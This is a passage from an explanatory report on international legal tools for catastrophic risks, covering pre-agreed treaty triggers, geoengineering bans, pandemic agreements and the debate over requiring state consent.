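False alarms also damage trust, especially if officials present an early warning as a firm prediction. The WHO declared its first PHEIC in 2009 over a new strain of influenza. The disease was milder than many had feared, and in 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities, including the WHO, of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. Astronomers handled 2024 YR4 better by publishing the impact probability each time it changed and saying from the start that it would most likely fall to zero.

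## Tying a warning to a required response

Most international warning systems do not oblige anyone to respond, so governments were free to wait after the WHO raised the alarm about COVID-19. Similarly, Rhodes and Kemp found that the main climate treaties have no mechanism for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point, a level of warming beyond which something like an ice sheet keeps changing even if the warming stops. Brookings' *Governing Earth system tipping points* also finds that the institutions needed to act on knowledge of these risks are missing.

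A trigger agreed in advance can close this gap. The drafter has to decide what to measure, who measures it, what level activates the trigger, what response is then required and how that response ends.

### Five possible consequences

The consequence can be anything from a meeting to a ban.

| Consequence | What governments must do | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | Discuss the danger with other states | Fish Stocks Agreement, for threatened stocks |
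| Duty to explain inaction | Act, or give reasons for not acting | European Systemic Risk Board |
| Pre-agreed measure | Carry out a response chosen beforehand | Fish Stocks Agreement, through reference points |
| Automatic pause | Stop until the parties agree how to continue | Antarctic krill fishery |
| Ban until safety is shown | Keep the activity from starting | Central Arctic Ocean agreement, London Protocol |

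The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that migrate widely or move between national waters and the high seas. States must consult "in good faith and without delay" when there is evidence of overfishing or when someone is developing a new fishery, and any interested state can ask for talks. A duty like this is easy to accept because it commits nobody to a result, but that also means fish stocks can collapse while the talks continue.

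A duty to explain inaction is slightly stronger. The European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. A government or regulator that receives a recommendation from the board must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. In 2016 the board warned eight countries about their housing markets, and in 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them because the dangers remained.

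This duty suits unfamiliar dangers because states do not have to agree beforehand on the right response. A court could also use the government's written reasons as evidence when judging due diligence.

### Reference points in fisheries

The Fish Stocks Agreement also contains the best-developed model of a pre-agreed measure. States must set reference points for each stock, which are values, estimated by an agreed scientific procedure, that describe the state of the stock or of the fishing. Managers aim for target reference points and should keep the risk of crossing limit reference points very low. States must also decide in advance what they will do if fishing exceeds these points, and take that action "without delay" if it does.

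Many fisheries managers add a warning level between the target and the limit. In the Mediterranean, crossing this level should start "pre-negotiated management measures", according to a document from the regional fisheries commission (GFCM, 2014).

Suppose several countries share a fish stock with a target of 400,000 tonnes, a warning level of 300,000 and a limit of 150,000. They agree to catch 20% of the stock each year while it stays above the warning level. Below that level, the percentage falls steadily as the stock shrinks, reaching zero at the limit.

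| Size of stock | Share they may catch | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 tonnes | 20% | 80,000 tonnes |
| 300,000 tonnes | 20% | 60,000 tonnes |
| 225,000 tonnes | 10% | 22,500 tonnes |
| 150,000 tonnes or less | 0% | None |

The countries negotiate this rule once, before anyone knows when the cuts will come. In a bad year they only have to apply it, and the fishing companies have known for years what to expect.

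Managers had traditionally aimed for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can supply year after year. The agreement instead treats the fishing rate that produces this yield as a minimum standard for the limit, a change Earth Negotiations Bulletin called a significant step forward. If scientists know too little about a stock to set reference points, states must set provisional ones and monitor the fishery more closely. They can base the provisional points on similar, better-known stocks. For a new fishery, states must adopt cautious limits until they have enough data to judge its effects.

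Reference points work less well when countries agree on the total catch but not on how to share it. For years, the countries fishing for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic accepted the same scientific advice but set national quotas that added up to more than the advised catch. In 2025 their scientific advisers recommended cutting the catch by about 70%. A treaty on a global danger would have the same problem if it set a total response without setting each country's share.

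### The Antarctic krill pause

Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. The commission that manages Antarctic fisheries has set a catch limit of 5.61 million tonnes a year for the south-west Atlantic. But fishing must stop at 620,000 tonnes until the commission's members agree how to divide the larger catch among smaller areas, because heavy fishing in one place could leave the local penguins without food. The catch first reached that level in 2025, and the fishery closed months early.

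The pause is strong because it continues if negotiations fail, so countries that want to catch more have to persuade the others. By contrast, a companion rule that spread the 620,000 tonnes among four areas had an expiry date, and it lapsed in 2024 when the members could not agree to renew it. The drafter of a trigger therefore has to decide what happens when states disagree, as they usually do about a contested danger.

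### Bans that wait for evidence

The Central Arctic Ocean agreement covers about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas around the North Pole. Ice kept fishing fleets out until recently, and scientists know little about the fish there. Nine countries and the European Union signed the agreement in 2018, and it took effect in 2021. They may not let their ships fish there commercially unless a regional fisheries organisation or the parties have adopted conservation rules. The parties run a joint research programme and use its findings to consider whether the stocks could support a fishery.

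The agreement lasts until 2037 and then renews every five years unless a party objects, so a single country can end it. It was unusually easy to negotiate because nobody was fishing there and no company had to give up a business. This is a reason to regulate a dangerous technology before an industry develops around it, although the evidence of danger is weakest at that stage.

The London Protocol, a 1996 treaty hosted by the UN shipping agency, IMO, bans dumping waste at sea unless it is on an approved list. Even listed wastes, such as dredged mud and fish waste, need a permit. The parties added carbon dioxide to the list in 2006 so that companies could store it under the seabed, and removed sewage sludge in 2022.

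A list of permitted substances deals well with unstudied wastes, because dumping them is illegal until someone makes a case for allowing it. But the protocol's list covers only the disposal of waste. In the 2000s, companies planned to scatter iron in the sea to make plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. They were not simply throwing the iron away, so it was unclear whether the ban applied.

### Solar geoengineering

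Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. According to *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024), the most widely discussed method is to spray sulphur particles into the stratosphere from aircraft. This might cool the planet quickly, but it could also disrupt the monsoon, damage the ozone layer and change rainfall in countries that never agreed to it.

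The spraying might have to continue for centuries. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so if a war or an economic collapse grounded the aircraft, the warming they had been masking would return quickly. Researchers call this termination shock. It is the main reason Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022, *Climate Endgame*) think spraying could improve the middling outcome of climate change but make the worst outcomes worse.

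The nearest thing to a worldwide ban on geoengineering is a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity. They agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place without an "adequate scientific basis" and proper consideration of the risks. They exempted small studies in controlled settings and reaffirmed the decision in 2016. But the decision is not binding, and the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, has not joined the convention. The parties also did not specify who decides when the scientific basis is adequate, so it is unclear what would end the ban.

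States have since struggled to agree on anything more. Sulyok (2025) reports in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination* that Switzerland withdrew a proposal on research at the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024 after African countries objected. Later that year, some parties to the biodiversity convention reportedly tried and failed to add a condemnation of rogue experiments to a decision.

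The parties to the London Protocol have gone further, but only for the sea. In 2008 they resolved to allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, and in 2013 they adopted an amendment to make such rules binding. The amendment bans listed geoengineering activities unless the list allows a permit, and ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed. A new technique would therefore be outside the ban until the parties added it, which is the reverse of the protocol's rule on dumping. The parties are considering other techniques, including brightening clouds over the sea, but the amendment would not cover spraying particles into the stratosphere.

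The amendment is also not in force. Two-thirds of the more than 50 parties must accept it. Britain became the first to do so in 2016, and only six had accepted it by early 2024, according to Gupta and colleagues. At the 2025 meeting, countries were reminded again that the amendment needed more acceptances (IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*). A working group was still refining the definitions of the techniques, according to IAPH's *Global Shipping Regulators Warn of Negative Impacts of Marine Geoengineering*.

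### The proposed non-use agreement

More than 490 academics and 1,900 civil society organisations have called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Gupta and colleagues looked for precedents and found no single model, but several useful elements. The chemical weapons treaty bans research aimed at making the weapons. The ban on mining in Antarctica stopped an industry before it began. A 1976 treaty already forbids hostile uses of environmental modification, although Rhodes and Kemp point out that its preamble describes peaceful uses favourably.

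Gupta and colleagues also cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which went ahead despite American opposition and still influenced American policy. The comparison is weaker than it looks because every country that gives up landmines reduces the number of people injured by them, whereas a single determined country might be able to cool the whole planet. A ban on cooling that left out the countries able to do it would therefore achieve much less.

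Sulyok argues that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm already limits solar geoengineering, even for countries outside any such treaty. The duty covers foreseeable risks, which would include termination shock because scientists have described it in detail. On the most demanding interpretation, states would have to give up the technology. When Sulyok's article appeared in May 2025, no court had found a breach of the duty without actual harm. Two months later, the International Court of Justice confirmed that such a breach is possible, which strengthens the argument.

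But the duty requires due diligence. A government that sprayed particles could reply that it was preventing worse harm from warming, and a court would have to compare two uncertain futures. Computer modelling and laboratory work, which pose no direct risk to other countries, would probably not breach the duty.

### The case against a ban

The main argument against banning solar geoengineering is that the world might need it. Suppose that in 2050 extreme heat ruined harvests on several continents. Cutting emissions would take decades to lower temperatures, whereas particles in the stratosphere can do so within months. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. If a ban had also stopped research, governments would have to either use an untested remedy or go without it.

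A ban also mainly restrains governments that take law seriously. Those governments might be the most likely to test solar geoengineering carefully and publish the results, in which case a ban would leave the knowledge to less careful governments and companies. Supporters of the technology add that it could give countries that are cutting emissions too slowly more time.

Opponents fear that countries would use this time to cut emissions even more slowly, and that a research programme would create scientists and companies with an interest in using the technology. Both effects are plausible, but their size is hard to estimate. Termination shock is a more specific danger, and it applies to large-scale use, not to research. Once the particles were masking a lot of warming, stopping suddenly would be dangerous, so a decision to start might be very hard to reverse. Waiting is easier to reverse if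 research continues.

That is a good reason to treat deployment and research differently. Legal Planet's *How much should we worry about climate tipping points* (2023) describes a proposal for a moratorium on deployment and an international system for regulating research. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers have also recommended an EU-wide moratorium. Unlike the biodiversity decision, a treaty of this kind should state what evidence would reopen the question and who would assess it.

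### Tail risk treaties

Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would rapidly step up action when early signs of catastrophic change appeared. The name refers to the tail of a statistical distribution, which contains the unlikely but extreme outcomes. Kemp and colleagues describe the trigger as early-warning indicators of potential abrupt change. Neither work lists the indicators or the commitments, so the idea is still an outline.

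One possible indicator is a loss of resilience. A forest close to a tipping point may recover more slowly after each drought, and satellites can measure this. A treaty might require the parties to cut emissions faster and pay for an emergency programme to protect the forest if an independent panel found slower recovery across the Amazon for five years running.

Governments might find such a promise easier to make in advance because they may never have to keep it. If the measures would cost $100 billion and there is a 5% chance of needing them, the expected cost is $5 billion. Governments also do not yet know which countries the change will hurt most, so they have more reason to want a rule that is fair to all.

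The same feature makes the promise less reliable. When the trigger is met, governments owe the whole $100 billion, and some may withdraw or dispute the data. Paying part of the cost into a fund beforehand would keep that money available even if some governments changed their minds.

Economic theory gives another reason to fix a number in advance. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) shows that treaties can easily coordinate countries around a known threshold if avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Each country can see that falling short would bring disaster on itself. If nobody knows where the threshold is, coordination usually fails, because each country can hope that there is still room for its emissions.

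Laboratory games suggest something similar. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. In each of ten rounds, players could pay zero, two or four tokens into a common fund. They kept their remaining tokens if the fund reached a threshold and lost 90% of them if it didn't.

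Some groups initially knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they received a surprise warning that it was close to 150. They then contributed significantly more than groups that received no warning, but the researchers concluded that this might not be enough to reach the threshold. Five players could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had contributed less than 50 by then could not reach 150.

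Warnings also had to be precise. In an earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a warning that reduced uncertainty about the threshold by 70% made no difference, but one that reduced it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

A treaty can set a precise threshold even when no precise natural one is available. But crossing a legal threshold does not itself trigger a disaster, so it deters countries less than a known physical tipping point would. The treaty therefore has to give countries other reasons to comply.

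### How triggers fail

A trigger can measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s Canadian scientists judged the cod stock off Newfoundland partly by how much commercial trawlers caught per hour. The crews kept finding the remaining shoals, so catch rates stayed high while the stock collapsed. The government closed the fishery in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

The World Bank made a different mistake with the pandemic bonds it issued in 2017. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose money and poor countries would receive it. For Ebola, one condition was at least 20 deaths in a second country. The 2018–2020 epidemic in the DRC killed more than 2,000 people, but few of them died abroad, so the bonds paid nothing. The condition measured the disease's spread across borders rather than the DRC's need for help. Using several indicators reduces the risk of such a mismatch,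 especially if any one of them is enough to start the cheaper measures.

Even a good indicator may be hard to measure. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, warns that reference points are often arbitrary and known only approximately. In the earlier example, fishing must stop when the stock falls to 150,000 tonnes. If the stock is really 140,000 tonnes but the survey overestimates it by 30%, the countries will think they have 182,000 tonnes and catch almost 8,000. To allow for errors this large, they would have to stop fishing at a survey estimate of 195,000 tonnes. Fishing companies would object to the margin, and each side could hire its own scientists, so the treaty should name the body whose estimate counts.

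People also change their behaviour to avoid a trigger or to profit from it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if prices fell by 7%. As prices approached that level, investors rushed to sell before the markets closed, which made prices fall faster. The authorities dropped the rule within a week. A company that expected a pause on a dangerous technology might similarly hurry to finish its work first, so the treaty may need milder limits that begin well before the pause.

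Governments can also game a rule by misusing its exemptions. After the International Whaling Commission halted commercial whaling in the 1980s, Japan killed thousands of whales under permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice held that the permits for one Antarctic programme were not for the purposes of scientific research. Governments could abuse the research exemptions for geoengineering in a similar way unless someone other than the government running the experiment decides what counts as research.

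Finally, a trigger may come too late. Milkoreit (2025) writes in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that warm-water coral reefs have already reached their tipping point and will probably die back over the next two decades. Measures triggered by dying reefs would now start too late to prevent this.

The trigger therefore has to allow for the time the response takes. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which the West Antarctic ice sheet begins an irreversible decline at about 2°C of warming. If the planet warms 0.25°C a decade and the agreed measures take 20 years to stop the warming, temperatures will rise another 0.5°C after the trigger is met. The trigger would have to be no higher than 1.5°C, a level Milkoreit, Yamineva and colleagues expect the world to pass soon. A treaty negotiated now with that trigger would need its emergency measures to be already under way when it took effect.

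## Getting states bound and keeping them bound

Even a well-designed trigger binds only the states that consent to it. A state has to consent to the same treaty more than once, so its government has several chances to refuse (Pavel 2025, *The ethics of state consent to international law*). Its diplomats accept the final text and a representative signs it, but the treaty binds the state only after the national authorities ratify it. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000 but never ratified it.

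### How states avoid obligations

A government can also weaken or escape a duty after joining a treaty, for example by making a reservation, a statement that it accepts the treaty except for a particular rule.

| What a state can do | Tools it mainly weakens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | All of them | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Make a reservation | Any duty that a court or arbitrator would enforce | Cuba joined the convention on the law of treaties but rejected its procedure for settling disputes |
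| Block consensus | Inspections and stress tests | American opposition in 2001 ended talks on inspections for biological weapons |
| Invoke national security | Impact assessment and reporting | The United States may keep nuclear inspectors away from activities it considers important to its security |
| Refuse access | Early warning | The WHO cannot investigate an outbreak on the spot without the country's consent |
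| Withdraw | Triggers and bans | Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling |

Drafters can limit reservations and withdrawal. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Paris Agreement forbid reservations. A treaty can also require a long notice period before a state leaves, though the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. But making a treaty harder to leave gives hesitant governments more reason not to join.

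### Why one absent state can matter so much

If a country that produces 5% of the world's greenhouse gases stays out of a treaty to halve emissions, global emissions still fall by 47.5% instead of 50%. But with some catastrophic risks, a single accident anywhere could harm everyone.

Suppose 20 countries each have one laboratory that works on dangerous viruses. Each laboratory has a 1% chance per year of starting a pandemic without safeguards and a 0.01% chance with them. If no country adopts the safeguards, the total risk is about 18% a year. If all 20 do, it is 0.2%. If 19 do, the risk is about 1.2%, six times as high as with full membership, and the one absent country accounts for more than four-fifths of it.

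In this example the treaty is still well worth having, because it cuts the risk from 18% to 1.2%. But if ten of the 19 regulated laboratories moved to the country with no rules, the risk would rise above 10%. The seabed judges had the same concern in 2011, when they refused to let companies seek out the most lenient sponsoring state.

The number of members is therefore a poor measure of how well such a treaty works. A virus-safety treaty with 190 members would do little if the few countries with the riskiest laboratories stayed out. Missing members matter less when one capable country can protect everyone, for example by deflecting an asteroid.

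### Two health agreements, two forms of consent

WHO members negotiated two pandemic agreements in parallel, with different rules on consent. Under an opt-out rule, the amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every state that does not reject them by a deadline, while the Pandemic Agreement binds only states that ratify it. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, traces the difference to the WHO's constitution, which has separate articles for regulations and treaties.

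| | Amended health regulations | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How a state becomes bound | It does not object in time | It ratifies |
| Adopted | 1 June 2024 | 20 May 2025 |
| In force | 19 September 2025 | Not yet |
| States bound at first | 182 of 196 | None so far |
| What is holding it up | Nothing, except in states that objected | An annex due in May 2027, then 60 ratifications |

The opt-out was much faster. Less than 16 months after adoption, the amendments bound most of the world, including many governments that would probably have taken years to ratify a treaty. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had a year longer than the others because they had rejected an earlier change that shortened the timetable.

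That change reduced the time for objections from 18 months to 10. It probably meant that fewer states were bound at the outset, because seven of the 11 that objected said they did so only because their parliaments had not yet approved the amendments. Those seven promised to withdraw their objections after approval. With a slightly longer deadline, several of them might not have objected.

The other four had political reasons. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the US health department (HHS), said the amendments would let the WHO "order global lockdowns". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the country could cooperate without "ceding away America's treasured sovereignty". The claim about lockdowns was wrong because, as Munoz Tellez points out, the Director-General's recommendations are still not binding and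 the WHO has no power to enforce the regulations.

An opt-out makes such accusations easier to make, because a state can become bound by doing nothing. HHS stressed that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. Requiring ratification did not prevent a backlash either. In the same press release, Senator Ron Johnson attacked the Pandemic Agreement along with the amendments, although the agreement could not have bound the United States without its consent.

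The rejections weaken the regulations less than one might expect from the list of countries, because a state that rejected the amendments must still follow the older regulations, including the duty to report outbreaks. The new "pandemic emergency" is also a PHEIC by definition, so the existing alarm system still covers these states. It is less clear whether they can sit on the new committee that oversees the regulations.

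Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt its annex on sharing pathogens, which is still unfinished. Under the annex, countries would quickly provide samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Governments originally aimed to adopt it in May 2026. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they said in November that they would finish it in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

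The dispute goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO. Foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The refusal was dangerous because other countries needed the samples to track the virus, but it was also the main way a poorer country could make richer ones negotiate. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a system for sharing influenza samples and some of the benefits of using them.

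The opt-out was faster and covered more states, but the amendments to the health regulations also required less of states than the Pandemic Agreement. Governments submitted more than 300 proposals for the regulations and adopted a much milder selection by consensus. They left much of the harder bargaining over vaccines and technology to the Pandemic Agreement. An opt-out works best for updating rules that states already accept, and many more states might have objected if the amendments had required them to give up money or vaccines.

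### Framework treaties and ozone adjustments

A framework treaty sets out a general aim and creates regular meetings, leaving specific duties to later agreements called protocols. States find it easy to join because it requires little of them at first. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

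A framework treaty does not guarantee a strong protocol. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew from it. Each protocol needs fresh consent, so a government can belong to the framework and avoid the substantial duties in its protocols.

The Montreal Protocol reduces this problem with a procedure called adjustment, which lets the parties tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without asking each state to ratify the change. They try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party after six months, even one that voted against it. A state that cannot accept this has to leave the treaty.

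The parties used this procedure in 1990 to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. They have never had to vote, but the possibility of a vote probably discourages parties from holding out.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol cannot add a new chemical. When the parties wanted to control HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, they needed an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They adopted it in 2016 and it took effect in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

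States accepted majority decisions on ozone partly because the subject was narrow, industry was finding substitutes, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for them. A treaty on another danger could use the same procedure for details likely to change as the science develops, such as trigger levels or the list of viruses that require special laboratories. Governments are much less likely to let a majority decide whether they must close an industry.

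### Trade measures against outsiders

The Montreal Protocol also made staying out expensive. Its parties had to ban trade with non-parties in the controlled chemicals, and later in some products containing them, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the ban by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits. These rules helped persuade several countries to join, including South Korea, which exported a lot of electronics and appliances. The protocol now has 198 parties.

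Trade measures work only if a treaty's members control much of the market and the country outside it wants to sell something related to the danger. Such measures would put little pressure on a government that kept a secret weapons laboratory and exported oil. They may also breach WTO rules, although nobody has challenged the ozone treaty's measures at the WTO.

States pressed in this way may consent only grudgingly. *Against Consent* (Guzman, 2011) gives the example of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which most developing countries would rather not have had but accepted as a condition of joining the organisation. Compliance has been a major problem. The ozone parties lowered this risk by combining the trade ban with financial help and extra time for developing countries.

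### The Security Council

The UN Security Council comes closest to being able to legislate for the world. All UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. A decision needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block it by voting against it.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Every state must pass and enforce laws that bar such groups from acquiring these weapons, control related materials, and report on what it has done. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan immediately, although they had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new treaty would have taken years and might never have included them.

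Many governments disliked having 15 states write laws for nearly 200. Almost all states have since sent at least one report, but some still lack the laws or staff to carry out the resolution. The resolution also places no limits on the permanent members' own weapons, because they would have vetoed any attempt to do so. This is a serious weakness if the most dangerous activities happen in the most powerful countries.

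Resolution 2177, adopted in September 2014, declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states sponsored it. It called on governments to lift the travel and border restrictions isolating the affected countries, but did not order them to. Some kept their restrictions. The resolution mainly brought political attention and helped the UN organise a large emergency mission.

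The UN Security Council can act within a day if its permanent members agree. In 2020 it took until 1 July to adopt its first resolution on COVID-19, largely because China and the United States disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. In 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have treated climate change as a security issue. A treaty should therefore not depend on the Council to raise an alarm or start a response, though the Council could strengthen a response that other bodies had begun.

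### Custom and duties owed to everyone

Customary law can bind a state that has joined no treaty. Markus Gehring's *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that this was a central result of the International Court of Justice's climate opinion. The Court did not decide whether leaving the climate treaties could itself breach the customary duty to cooperate, but Gehring doubts that a state outside the treaties could comply with that duty without working closely with their members.

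Customary law is easier to establish than a treaty that every state ratifies, but it cannot create an inspection system or set a 24-hour reporting deadline. It usually takes years to form, and a state that has objected consistently from the beginning may be exempt. For a new technology, a court may find no common state practice.

Customary law depends on what states accept as law, so their votes can be evidence of it. On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly endorsed the climate opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States voted against it (Volcovici, 2026, *UN backs world court climate opinion; U.S. among few to oppose*). The resolution is not binding, but *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Northeastern University School of Law, 2026) describes it as states affirming what they believe the law requires. The major emitters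 had successfully pressed for milder wording, according to *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (The Jordan Times, 2026), so the large majority is better evidence that the duty exists than of how much it requires.

Erga omnes obligations widen the group of states that can complain of a breach. When The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya minority, the International Court of Justice let the case proceed, although The Gambia was not itself injured, because all parties to the Genocide Convention had a common interest in compliance. A similar claim could help with a global danger by letting any country sue before it suffers the harm.

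But the defendant must still have accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Court confirmed this in 1995, in Portugal's case against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about oil near East Timor. It agreed that the duty to respect peoples' right to self-determination is owed to all states, but it could not hear the case because it would have had to rule on whether Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction, had acted lawfully.

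The Marshall Islands faced the same obstacle in 2014, when it accused nine nuclear-armed states of failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a way that let the cases begin. In 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands sued.

In an advisory opinion of May 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held by four votes to three that states may never act in ways that could irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystems on which life depends. It classed this prohibition as jus cogens, a small group of rules, including the bans on genocide and slavery, that bind every state and override any treaty. If other courts agreed, a state could not escape the rule by withholding consent.

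That is uncertain. Lang and Koecke's *Rising to the Occasion* notes that the International Court of Justice acknowledged the regional court's opinion a few weeks later but neither repeated nor rejected this finding. Gehring thinks the International Court's view that climate duties are erga omnes is only a small step from treating them as jus cogens. The step may be larger, because an erga omnes obligation determines who can object to a breach, whereas a jus cogens rule also limits what states can agree to among themselves. A jus cogens rule against irreversible damage would also need a clearer test of what is irreversible, and an emitter could still dispute whether its conduct met that test.

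### The case against consent

Guzman argues that international lawyers overvalue consent. If every affected state can refuse a new rule, states can adopt only rules that benefit all of them. Requiring consent protects each state from harmful changes but also blocks changes that would help almost everyone.

Suppose a safety rule would benefit nine countries by $10 billion each and cost a tenth country $5 billion. The net gain would be $85 billion, but the tenth country would have no reason to agree without compensation. The others could pay it $6 billion and still be much better off. The tenth country might then demand $60 billion, because it knows how much the others need its consent. Talks could fail even though a deal could leave every country better off.

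Guzman argues that perfect compliance is a poor goal, since states would comply perfectly with a rule that people must breathe in oxygen, yet the rule would change nothing. The ban on war crimes is valuable if it prevents some of them, even though armies often break it. Defenders of consent may still object that states ignore rules they have not accepted, but states also break many rules they have accepted.

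This answer works less well for a disaster that a single violation could cause. Preventing half of all war crimes spares many victims, but if half of the dangerous laboratories ignored a rule, the annual risk in the earlier example would still be nearly 10%. That is better than 18%, so Guzman's point still holds, though less strongly. Inspecting the remaining laboratories would be hard, because an unwilling government would also keep inspectors out.

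Guzman's modest remedy is for states to give more weight to non-binding standards from international organisations and courts, and to expect each other to comply with them.

In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) studied competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism to see whether states are moving away from consent. Formal international law remained largely consensual in these fields, but governments increasingly worked around it through informal bodies and unilateral action. On terrorist financing, for example, the Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members, writes standards for the whole world and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks treat those countries as risky, so governments that had no vote on the standards have a strong incentive to follow them.

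The task force's method is quick and needs no treaty, but it depends on the economic power of the states that run it. Krisch finds that hierarchy is often pronounced in such arrangements. Benvenisti and Downs raise the same concern in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*. When states abandon consent, they may get rule by the strongest governments instead of rule by a majority.

### The defence of consent

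*State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (Besson 2016) defends state consent on democratic grounds. Well-informed people who argue in good faith still disagree about what international law should require, and the world has no parliament where they can settle this as equals. Requiring each democratic state's consent gives its people an equal voice and helps small countries resist large ones.

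Besson treats a democratic state's refusal to consent as an exception to the law's authority, but does not think that authority comes from consent. The argument therefore gives less protection to an authoritarian government, which cannot easily claim to speak for its people, and to a state whose refusal would deny others equal treatment.

Follesdal (2022), in *The Significance of State Consent*, argues for requiring a state's consent on more general grounds: it makes it harder for other states to dominate the country, recognises the country as an equal, and lets others predict what it will do. Even an authoritarian government's promise is useful to its neighbours. Follesdal accepts that requiring unanimity can let a state hold up an agreement to get a larger share of the benefits. He thinks majority voting suits states that trust each other not to exploit differences in power and that expect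 to be on the winning side fairly often. European Union members fit that description better than the world's states as a whole.

Pavel disputes that unlimited freedom to refuse international rules protects sovereignty, because a state is secure only if other states are bound to respect it. A low-lying island state can reject every treaty it dislikes and still lose its territory to other countries' emissions. Its government needs rules that bind the emitters whether or not they agree.

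The strongest objection to requiring consent for rules on catastrophic risks is that a weak state can refuse a rule but still be exposed to dangers it has not accepted. Deciding by majority vote is difficult in practice, though, because the states able to create the worst dangers are often the most powerful and can ignore a vote that goes against them. Majority voting is therefore most promising for updating a treaty these states have already joined. Getting them to join will usually take bargaining, trade pressure, or fear of the danger.

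### Will the climate opinion make negotiators more cautious?

The 2025 climate opinion is close to what Guzman recommended, a court statement that does not bind states but that they are expected to take seriously. Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, two American experts on climate negotiations, worry that it may have "unintended chilling effects on the conduct of global climate diplomacy" (quoted by Lang and Koecke).

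Negotiators often reach agreement by choosing vague words or putting a promise in a non-binding decision. If a court later gives those words legal weight, governments may refuse to accept them next time. The annual meetings of a treaty's members, which *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes as essentially "international legislatures", rely heavily on non-binding decisions. The Court said that binding and non-binding texts, including decisions of these meetings, can supply the standards for judging due diligence. Verfassungsblog's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* cites an estimate that more than 900 decisions under the climate treaties might now be legally relevant.

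*ICJ*, an article in the campaigners' newsletter ECO, reported that several governments at the climate talks were nervous and insisted that the talks were for collaboration, not litigation. ECO replied that the opinion only explains what collaboration requires. Lucas Carlos Lima similarly argues that negotiators "must now work within law, not around it".

Lang and Koecke accept that courts must respect the limits of their role, but doubt that judges should stay silent on the most urgent problem. They also note that the Court avoided ruling on the responsibility of particular states. IDOS's *A tool for turbulent times?* presents the opinion as an addition to diplomacy, not a replacement. Fisher and Gordhan (2026), in *‘Hope With Teeth’*, welcome the reminder that the words negotiators fight over have consequences.

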